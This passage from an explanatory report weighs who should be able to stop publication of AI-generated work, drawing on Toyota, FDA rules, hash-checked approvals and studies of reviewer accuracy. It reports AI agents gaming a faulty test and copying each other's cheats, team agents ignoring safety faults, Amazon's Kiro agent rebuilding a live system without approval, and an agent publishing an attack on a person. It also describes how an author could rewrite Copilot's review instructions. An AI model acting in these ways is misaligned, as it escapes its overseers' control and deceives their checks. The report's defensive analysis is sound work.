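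The FDA has already applied the drug rule to AI-written material. In its warning letter to Purolea, it required that, if the company resumes production and uses AI for tasks such as drafting procedures, an authorised person in its quality unit review and clear whatever the AI agent produces. These documents are internal rather than published, but an error in a procedure can spoil every batch made under it.

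### Any member of staff, and Toyota's cord

Any worker on Toyota's assembly lines who notices a fault can call for a stop by pulling the andon cord, which lights up a signal. Toyota UK's *Andon* explains that every employee may stop the line over a threat to quality. When a reader asked whether the line really stops each time, the company replied that the team leader first gets time to deal with the problem.

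In Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), Mark Graban, a consultant who writes about Toyota's methods, draws on a handbook by Liker and Meier to describe what happens when a worker pulls the cord. An alarm sounds and a yellow light turns on, but the line keeps moving towards its next "fixed position", the point at which workers finish one complete cycle of tasks. The team leader has about 5 to 30 seconds to arrive, help correct the fault and pull the cord again. If the leader does this in time, the line never stops. Otherwise it stops at the fixed position, where nobody is halfway through a task.

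Even then, only one segment of the line stops. Small buffers between segments hold about ten minutes of work at most in total, which keeps the next segment supplied. Restarting is slow because everyone has to coordinate their work again, so Toyota prefers to solve problems before the line stops.

Toyota needs many team leaders to respond this quickly. Graban's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (Lean Blog, 2012) reports an average of one for every eight workers. Workers there pulled the cord almost constantly, but Graban saw the line stop once. AllAboutLean, a website about manufacturing, estimates that a leader reaches the worker in about fifteen seconds, on a line where a new car arrives every minute or two.

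Once the line is moving again and no one is calling, the team leader is supposed to investigate what caused earlier calls and prevent them from recurring, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026). If the leader can't find a solution within a set period, usually five days, a group leader takes over and considers whether a wider policy is causing the problem, as Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) explains. A publisher could investigate repeated wrong figures in the same way, by asking why its AI system keeps misreading a certain kind of table.

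The cord works only if workers have permission to pull it, somebody comes quickly when they do, and the line stops if nobody comes. Graban contrasts this with a hospital whose "stop the line" scheme for patient safety sent calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. Staff could raise an alarm, but the work they were worried about would presumably have carried on.

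Workers may also decide that pulling the cord isn't worth the trouble. In 2007, BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* reported that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, but only twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Jeff Liker, a scholar of Toyota, gave Graban a more complicated explanation. Ford had created team leaders to answer the calls, but its finance department then announced that it would compare Dearborn with a plant that had none, and might abolish the role if its value wasn't proven. Liker believed that Ford's approach would have worked in time but couldn't prove it. It is very unlikely that Ford had a thousand times fewer problems, but the number of pulls doesn't show how many were necessary, and two plants are too few to separate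 the effects of mistrust and budget pressure.

How a worker is treated after a mistaken stop also matters. In Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Graban argues that pulling the cord has an immediate downside for the worker, whose name is attached to an interruption, whereas the harm from staying quiet falls later on someone else. If a supervisor is irritated by a second false alarm, the worker may not report a third problem. The Lean Enterprise Institute, writing about a plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors, quotes John Shook's view that managers who want workers to find problems have an "obligation to provide the means to do so".

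Letting anyone stop publication appeals to a publisher because a junior researcher or a web producer may know something that the official reviewer doesn't. But a power that everyone holds may go unused. A safety manager told a contributor to IRMI, an American publisher on risk and insurance, that a policy letting any worker stop a job had improved safety at his construction company, but he could not recall anyone ever stopping work. IRMI connects such cases with experiments by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. In one, 70% of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, compared with about 40% when others were present.

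Who should hold the authority also depends on how often they would use it. Liker and Meier advise companies to stabilise production and build a support structure before letting workers stop the line, because constant calls would overwhelm the people who answer them. The Washington Post's team needed one decision about its whole podcast feature. So many scripts failed in testing that, if every employee had been able to pause individual episodes, the team would have spent its days answering pauses.

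### Committees and outsiders

A committee can combine an economist, a lawyer and an editor, and no member has to face an angry chief executive alone. Sharma found that newsrooms often support their AI guidelines with committees drawn from several departments. Committees are good at deciding in advance which kinds of work need a specialist reader and which should not be published at all.

Committees are much worse at stopping Tuesday's housing briefing. Even if the members can meet before four, whoever noticed the error has to persuade a majority to stop the briefing. An organisation could let any member place a hold that lasts until the next meeting, but then the individual member has the authority to stop work, and the committee only decides whether to lift the hold.

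Clients and conference organisers have the advantage that their careers don't depend on the producing team, and they can refuse the work. But a refusal like Ilker Sezer's at Türkiye Today keeps a work out of only one publication, and its author can still offer it elsewhere.

An outsider also sees the work late. By the time a client receives a report, it has already passed its first release point. The client can still protect the wider public, but may have little time and no access to the material behind the report. An outsider's power to refuse work is therefore most useful as an additional safeguard, especially for a buyer like the Sun-Times, which could have rejected the reading list without King Features' permission.

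### An experiment with AI teams

Researchers have compared some of these arrangements with AI agents in place of staff. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made the two goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose how far to favour patients over savings.

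The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

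Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to try to fix it, and sometimes ignored the problem or treated it as another agent's job. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing the program, discovering the problem and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

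The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. A group chat helped some models but was unreliable. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring programmers to take their concerns to the project manager, who had no file-editing tools. Having agents criticise one another's work was no more dependable, even though programmers couldn't finish a part without a reviewer's approval and, in some versions, reviewers were told to look for dangers in the whole system.

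Naming a safety lead worked better. The project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file, including other agents' files. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher for teams with a lead than for ordinary teams. For teams with both a lead and a written safety specification, it was 32 points higher, and these teams were the most consistent. With one model, Claude Opus 4.1, the lead alone made almost no difference.

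Results on other tasks were mixed. One task involved a program that recommended news articles, where popular articles were often misinformation. A lead alone raised the safety score by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and a lead with a specification raised it by 8.5 points. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead who had authority over the team but sat outside the chain of command raised the team's ethics scores above a single agent's.

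The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so they can be fairly confident that the arrangements caused the differences in safety. They are less confident about the 84% figure because they only observed which agents tested and fixed the program. Cautious programs also do better on the sepsis score, because a program that treats everyone misses no one with sepsis, however expensive that is.

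The experiment is useful to human organisations mainly because it rules out fear as an explanation. Nobody could fire these agents, yet they still neglected problems outside their assigned parts. A company that divides a report among eight specialists may have the same trouble even if none of them fears speaking up. But the experiment can't show whether protection from reprisal matters, or whether people would accept a colleague as safety lead. The 26-point gain also can't be attributed to stop authority, because the lead could repair the work, which is a much larger power than holding it. The experiment does favour making one person responsible for the whole work.

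### A named person without real power

Naming someone to hold the authority can also make matters worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

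One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

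In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver, who may have been looking down, sat at the wheel. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they didn't operate while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was unlikely to be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

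The institute's reviewer could end up in much the same position if drafts arrive late, because the director could point to a named person who had the right to stop each one. Without a named reviewer, the director would at least have to explain why nobody was checking.

Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians had also had no way to see the malfunction. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. Publishing errors can become public within days, as the reading list did, so publishers should probably expect the same rush to blame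 an individual.

Someone should still hold the authority, though her argument is a reason to be careful about naming that person. The most useful protection is to require the reviewer's approval before a briefing goes out, so that a late delivery from the AI system causes a delay instead of an unread publication under the reviewer's name. The reviewer should also be able to refuse drafts they don't have time to read, and the records should show who set the deadline and who decided the number of briefings. The director is then accountable for the workload, and the reviewer is accountable only for what they had time to judge.

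### Many may pause, few may release

Since no candidate meets all five criteria, the institute could divide the power. Any staff member may pause a briefing by writing one sentence about what seems wrong. Only the reviewer and one other subject expert may release briefings, and nothing goes out at four unless one of them has released it. The director may override a hold, but only in writing.

The wide right to pause comes from Toyota, and the narrow right to release comes from the drug rule. A rota makes one of the two experts responsible for each day's briefings, because otherwise each might leave a problem to the other. That expert has to answer every pause within an hour and can lift it if the worry is mistaken. If nobody answers, the briefing stays paused. Software, including an AI reviewer, could also place pauses, but a person would still have to answer them.

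A nervous or spiteful colleague could pause everything, but the damage would be small as long as the expert on duty can lift a baseless pause in a few minutes. If it keeps happening, the institute can talk to the colleague. It should tolerate honest mistakes, though, or pauses will soon become as rare as the pulls at Dearborn, which had two a week.

An override needs stricter rules than a pause because it releases a work that someone competent considers faulty:

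1. The director, or one deputy named in advance, makes the decision. Neither may override a hold on a work that they wrote or prompted themselves.
2. They write it down before release, with the holder's objection in the holder's own words and the reason for going ahead.
3. It covers one version of one briefing. If the text changes afterwards, the briefing needs a new decision.
4. Silence never counts as an override, and neither does a missed deadline.
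5. The holder doesn't have to agree or sign, and doesn't answer for the fault they objected to if it later causes harm.

The institute could rule out overrides for a few faults that leave little room for judgement, such as an invented quotation, and allow no release until someone has removed the fault. The drug rule gives the quality unit the power to reject a batch and makes no provision for managers to overrule it. That is sensible for a medicine that might poison someone, but a ban on all overrides would suit publishing less well. The holder may be wrong about a matter of judgement, and holding back a correct but clumsy flood warning could do more harm than releasing it.

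The arrangement works less well when the person who holds the authority also made the work. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding that someone outside the quality unit had both released a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, and approved its manufacturing and quality control records. The company's written procedure also didn't mention the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches. The institute can avoid this problem by letting people pause their own work but not release it. A reviewer who only replaces 210,000 with 21,000 in the housing briefing hasn't become its author and can still release it. But if the reviewer rewrites its argument or prompts the AI system for a new draft, the second expert should release it.

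A holder's absence is easier to deal with, provided the institute has planned for it. When the reviewer is ill on a Wednesday, the second expert takes over, and if both are away, the eight briefings wait until Thursday. The institute shouldn't let just any available manager release them, because a manager who doesn't know the subject can only approve them without a proper check. A newsroom that can't wait a day needs more deputies, just as Toyota needs a team leader within a few seconds' walk. If it can't afford them, it should publish less AI-generated work at hours when nobody can check it.

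A chief executive who wants a work released is harder to restrain. At the institute this is the director, who can override a hold openly, in writing. The director has to read the objection first and can't claim afterwards that nobody raised one, but can still make a bad decision. If the director prompted the briefing personally, the first rule passes the decision to the deputy, who works for the director and may not feel free to refuse. The chair of the board would be a better choice. Even so, a determined chief executive can replace the reviewer or, as Ford's finance department threatened to do with its team leaders, abolish the post. The institute could require the board's approval before anyone removes a holder or cuts the reviewing budget, though a board that shares the chief executive's priorities will probably give it.

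In a one-person organisation, the same person writes the prompt, reviews the result and decides whether to override their own doubts. The FDA's guide allows one individual to handle both production and quality "in very limited circumstances". It recommends that another qualified person, who takes no part in production, periodically review the quality work. A solo publisher could ask a colleague elsewhere to read a sample of published pieces every month, which would reveal recurring problems but wouldn't stop a bad article before publication. To stop individual works, the publisher could set the system to hold every draft overnight and release it only if they approve it in the morning. With that setting, the operator of MJ Rathbun would have had to approve the attack on Shambaugh before it was published. Two solo publishers could also agree to hold each other's doubtful pieces, although either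 could withdraw if the agreement became inconvenient.

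## How is a stop carried out, and how much can software do?

The institute has decided that nothing is published until one of its two experts releases it. Its publishing system has to enforce that rule even when both experts are busy or away, and ensure that the published text is the one the expert approved.

### From draft to publication

The AI system saves each finished draft in a draft store, a folder that the public can't see. Its account can only add files to that folder. Only a separate publishing program has the publishing credential, the password or digital key required to publish on the website or through the email service, so the AI system can't publish anything itself. The institute could instead write "do not publish" in the AI system's instructions, but an AI system can disregard an instruction.

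An agent can also acquire a credential that nobody meant to give it. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, normally needs two people to approve its changes. According to people who spoke to the Financial Times, as relayed by Gizmodo, it once worked with an engineer who had unusually broad permissions, and Amazon's systems treated it as an extension of that engineer. It deleted and rebuilt part of a live system without anyone's approval, causing an outage in one part of mainland China. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), said the same could happen with any developer tool, and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Under either explanation, the agent should have had its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer's.

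When a draft reaches the store, the system calculates its *hash*, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one.

The reviewer's approval applies to one exact version of a briefing, identified by a hash calculated from its contents. Suppose the reviewer approves the housing briefing with the correct figure of 21,000, and the AI system then changes it back to 210,000 while tidying the formatting. Just before release, the publishing program recalculates the hash, finds that it doesn't match the approved one, and puts the briefing back on hold. This check detects changes only to material included in the hash. If the page loads a chart from another website, the chart can change after approval, so the institute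 should store its own copy and include it in the hash, along with the headline and the email's subject line.

Every draft briefing starts on hold and stays there until someone releases it. The expert on duty is responsible for each hold, which has a time limit, perhaps noon on the next working day. When the limit passes, the system alerts the second expert, and after a week it files the briefing as abandoned. Without an owner and a limit, a briefing that someone paused over a small doubt could sit until it was out of date, and staff would start looking for ways around the system.

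At four o'clock the publishing program sends out each briefing that has an expert's approval, a matching hash and no open pause. If it can't check one of these, for instance because the record of approvals is offline, it holds the briefing.

Some faults will still get through, and the institute then has to withdraw the briefing. It can replace the web page with a notice in minutes and use the hash to identify which partner sites received the faulty version, but it can't recall an email. It could therefore publish the page at four and send the email at five, leaving an hour to catch errors before they reach subscribers.

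### The same steps in software teams

Many programmers use GitHub, a website where teams store code and review changes to it. A programmer proposes a change through a *pull request*, which stays separate from the team's main version until someone merges it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team can protect its main version so that nobody can merge a change until a set number of reviewers have approved it. A reviewer can also block the merge by requesting changes.

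GitHub records which changes a reviewer approved, and a team can set it to cancel the approval if the proposed changes later differ from those approved. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that without this setting, an attacker could add harmful code after the review, just before the merge.

Anyone who asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to write a change can approve the result, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number. A team can also require approval at a second stage, between merging the code and putting it into use. According to an older version of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job that needs this approval has the status "Waiting" and fails if nobody approves it within 30 days. The job can use the passwords stored for that stage only after a reviewer approves it.

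These protections are weaker by default. Administrators can ignore them unless the team applies the rules to administrators too. If a reviewer who has blocked a change isn't available, anyone with permission to edit the code can dismiss the objection, unless the team restricts who may do so. *Branch protection rules*, from Britain's public health agency (UKHSA), closes some of these gaps by requiring teams to cancel outdated approvals and forbidding them to let anyone bypass a required pull request.

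### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would make senior engineers sign off AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The report drew on internal briefs and emails about a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. It also said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code.

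However, Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary, tighter controls on about 335 systems.

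Both accounts could be largely true if Amazon tightened the rules for all changes to those systems, not only those made with AI. The public evidence doesn't show whether managers planned the narrower rule and dropped it, or whether the newspaper misread the plan.

A sign-off rule for critical systems is probably better than one for AI-written code. In the only incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered this, because the engineer carried out the action. Such a rule would also work only if people recognised and reported their use of AI, as with Ars Technica's policy. A publisher can avoid this problem by holding everything bound for a certain page or mailing list, however it was written.

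### Output made separately for each reader

A hold on each item works for eight briefings a day but can't work for personalised output such as the Washington Post's podcasts. If the institute started sending each of its 6,000 subscribers a personal digest every week, nobody could read them all, so the power to stop would have to apply to something the digests share.

The reviewer could hold the *template* (the prompt, the layout and the pool of briefings that the AI system draws on). If one briefing proves wrong, removing it from the pool keeps it out of every later digest. The reviewer could also switch off the whole *feature*, which is much easier if the institute has a substitute ready, such as the same ordinary digest for everyone.

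Or the reviewer could read a random *sample* of the digests and hold the whole batch if any of them contains a serious fault. If one digest in 50 has an invented quotation, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance falls below 10%, although about six subscribers would still receive an invented quotation every week. Even finding no faults in 300 digests would show only that the rate is probably below about 1%, which could still mean 60 faulty digests a week. Sampling therefore usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. It also requires the institute to produce all the digests before sending any. If the AI system writes each one when a subscriber opens it, there is no batch to hold, and the reviewer has to rely on earlier tests and the off switch.

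Regular testing can help with output of this kind. The Reuters Institute reports that Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, limits its chatbot for migrants to selected official sources and its own journalism. The chatbot's supplier tests it regularly, and Factchequeado's staff evaluate it every two weeks. A fault that appears the day after an evaluation could mislead people for almost two weeks, so someone also needs the power to switch the chatbot off between evaluations.

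### What an automatic check can settle

Software can check all 6,000 digests if the question is narrow enough. A short program can search the source for every passage in quotation marks. Such a program would have held the Ars Technica article. A similar program could detect that the housing briefing's figure of 210,000 does not appear in the ministry's table.

These checks would miss some errors. The quotation program would approve a real sentence that an article attributes to the wrong person or uses out of context, unless it also checked the speaker and the surrounding text. The number program would accept a figure from the wrong row. Both would also hold some good work, such as a translated quotation or a correctly rounded figure, so a person has to be able to clear a hold quickly.

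Mathematics allows a much stronger check. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

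Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people must still check that the statement in Lean is the one they set out to prove. Checking the statement is far less work than checking the whole proof.

### A correct proof and a dispute about credit

OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later linked to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. With help from several AI models, the pair had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions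 and didn't get an answer.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the two approaches differ significantly. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, no independent process had tested the competing accounts.

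Lean can't determine where a proof's ideas came from, because a formal proof contains only definitions and logical steps. A system that published whatever Lean accepted would have released the proof on 6 September, when the verification finished. OpenAI's staff instead contacted the two mathematicians that day, offered a joint announcement, and published two days later.

Someone with stop authority could reasonably have held the proof for a few more days while a named person looked into the model's training data. A full investigation might have taken weeks, and a publisher can correct an unfair credit line afterwards more fully than it can undo a false accusation. But mathematicians' careers depend on who was first, and public attention is greatest on the day of the announcement.

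A checked proof can also be unfit to publish because it is hard to read. Buckmaster and Alpöge had verified their Euler result in Lean by 22 August and were working on a more readable version. According to Quanta Magazine, they released their papers early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers could "only be described as AI slop".

### AI reviewers

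No software can check ordinary prose the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, so organisations often ask a second language model to judge what the first has written. The Post did this with its podcast scripts, but invented quotations still reached listeners.

An AI reviewer did much better in one recent experiment. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some cheated by making their code return the wrong answer the faulty test expected. The AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

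Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. 172 agents saw the cheats in a shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them (34%) cheated too, compared with 7% of agents working alone in a separate experiment. Agents copied cheats much more often when the record marked them as accepted. In one comparison, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

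Vaid suggests that cheating spreads both because agents treat acceptance as permission and because they learn the method from the record. The second explanation fits the rejected cheats better, because agents can still learn from them how to pass the faulty test. If the institute's AI system uses earlier drafts as examples, it could copy the fault in a held briefing in the same way. The institute should probably keep held drafts out of anything the AI system reads, although Vaid has not yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread.

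Telling agents how the check worked also encouraged cheating. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after being told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that weren't told this and had an empty record. An AI writer told that its drafts will pass if every quotation matches a source might likewise drop the quotation marks and keep the false claim.

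The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have caught them all. The actual reviewer also had an easier job than a news editor, since the evidence was in the code and the rule was explicit. Every task was a programming problem, and most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which also served as the reviewer. Other models behaved differently; Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also used language models to confirm which submissions were cheats, so the results depend partly on AI reviewers.

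### Should software stop work but not release it?

A check for one kind of fault can justify a stop much more easily than a release. An invented quotation is reason enough to hold an article, but an article whose quotations all match could still contain a wrong figure or a libel. A mistaken release is also worse than a needless hold, because it reaches the public, while the hold wastes an expert's time. Even if an AI writer learns to satisfy the software, a person still has to approve the result.

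In September 2026, GitHub announced that teams can let its AI reviewer, Copilot, give approvals that count towards the number a pull request requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub's guide doesn't describe a matching setting that would let Copilot block a change.

There is a good case for accepting minor changes without human review. A team may have hundreds of spelling corrections to its documentation, and a tired engineer who approves them all unread adds nothing. Teams can also reverse most code changes, but not a sent email. Britain's Ministry of Justice, however, tells its developers that Copilot does not replace human review.

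Copilot also takes its review instructions from the version of the code that contains the proposed change, so the author can rewrite those instructions in the same pull request. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions, and it does little harm while Copilot only comments. Once Copilot's approval counts, a careless or malicious author, human or AI, could get a bad change approved this way. Teams should at least keep the instruction files off the list of files that Copilot may approve.

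If software can only stop work, reviewers may start to treat the absence of an alarm as approval and read less carefully. A check may also fail to run. GitHub lets a change through if a required check was skipped, so the institute should configure its own system to hold a briefing until every check has run and passed.

The sensible rule for the institute is that software may hold any item but may release only those in a series an expert has approved in advance. For example, the institute might publish a daily table of average rents, which a program copies from the ministry's database into a fixed layout. One of the experts can approve the layout and source once, using their release authority for the whole series. The software can then release each day's table if every number matches the database. If the AI system adds a sentence explaining why rents rose, the software holds that day's table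 until a person has read it.

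## What does a stop power catch, and what does it cost?

When the institute's software holds a rent table because of one new sentence, an expert has to read the sentence and decide whether it is true. The hold is worthwhile only if the expert notices most faults and the benefit of catching them outweighs the time spent reading and waiting. In recent studies, catch rates range from about 15% to almost 90%, depending on the fault, the reader and what the reader was looking for.

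### How many faults reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people in the United States did a task much like the institute reviewer's job. They checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure to check. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the written rules to detect.

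Based on these results, a reviewer has a good chance of noticing 210,000 where the ministry's table has 21,000. A briefing that copied the number correctly but misdescribed what it counted would be much harder to catch.

AI systems may now make fewer of the errors that are easy to catch. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write research papers, reports that human checkers examined four finished papers and found errors in one of 559 numbers and five of 150 claims. The claims were typically wrong because they covered a wider range of methods or settings than the study had tested.

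Omissions are hard to find too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because they missed different errors. The seven that none of them found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A publisher could therefore catch many more errors by running several AI reviewers instead of one, but false alarms, which Litvak didn't count, would also add up.

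Professionals catch most errors in the kinds of documents they know well. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, describes a test on 200 radiology reports with planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, less senior colleagues 80.0%, and GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, 82.7%. *For the record*, a review of software that transcribes speech into medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

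Ordinary publishing checks catch far less. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They also estimated that moderators at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, missed 78.8% of the non-existent references in submitted papers. When they compared 2,241 biology preprints with the published journal versions, they found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

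Anyone can look up a title in a few seconds, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. Moderators don't set out to check reference lists, and peer reviewers mostly judge the argument. The radiologists had the narrower job of finding errors. The institute should therefore tell its reviewer which faults to look for and use software to check that the sources exist.

### How trust in the AI system lowers the rate

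*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and to discount evidence that it is wrong. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants how they felt about AI a week before the task. Those who liked AI more let more wrong figures through. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

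Shaw and Nave's 2026 working paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a much stronger effect. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant whose answers were sometimes deliberately wrong. Across the experiments, participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People who trusted AI more accepted faulty answers more often.

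AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't carry over directly to a newsroom, because the radiologists were judging images rather than text and a system with that error rate would be a poor one.

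Other research is more encouraging about expert reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts a task from their own field, and among the nine, the bias was much weaker in the studies that did the same. Many of the others recruited online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of a sample of the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. A subject expert is probably a better reviewer than these online experiments suggest, but the mammogram study is a reason not to rely on expertise alone.

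Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help much by itself. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth and saw no meaningful improvement. Shaw and Nave combined a 20-cent bonus with immediate feedback on each answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this combination raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback, but the institute could easily try it. It could add a few drafts with known faults to the review queue, block them from publication, and tell the reviewer each week which ones they had missed. The institute could also use the results to measure how often its reviewers catch faulty drafts.

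The effort required to stop work also affects how often people do it. When Beck and colleagues required people to type in the correct value for every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without it). If a published fault does more harm than a needless hold, the reviewer should be able to hold back a briefing with one line and leave the correction for later.

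### What reviewing costs

Checking AI-written drafts can take more time than the drafts save. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

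Some of this work is avoidable. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies an AI system drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A publisher with 40 briefings to review might likewise ask how many are needed.

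Reviewers also stop sound work. In one table that Beck and colleagues used, the figure was right, but people had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see this. Only 21% judged it correctly.

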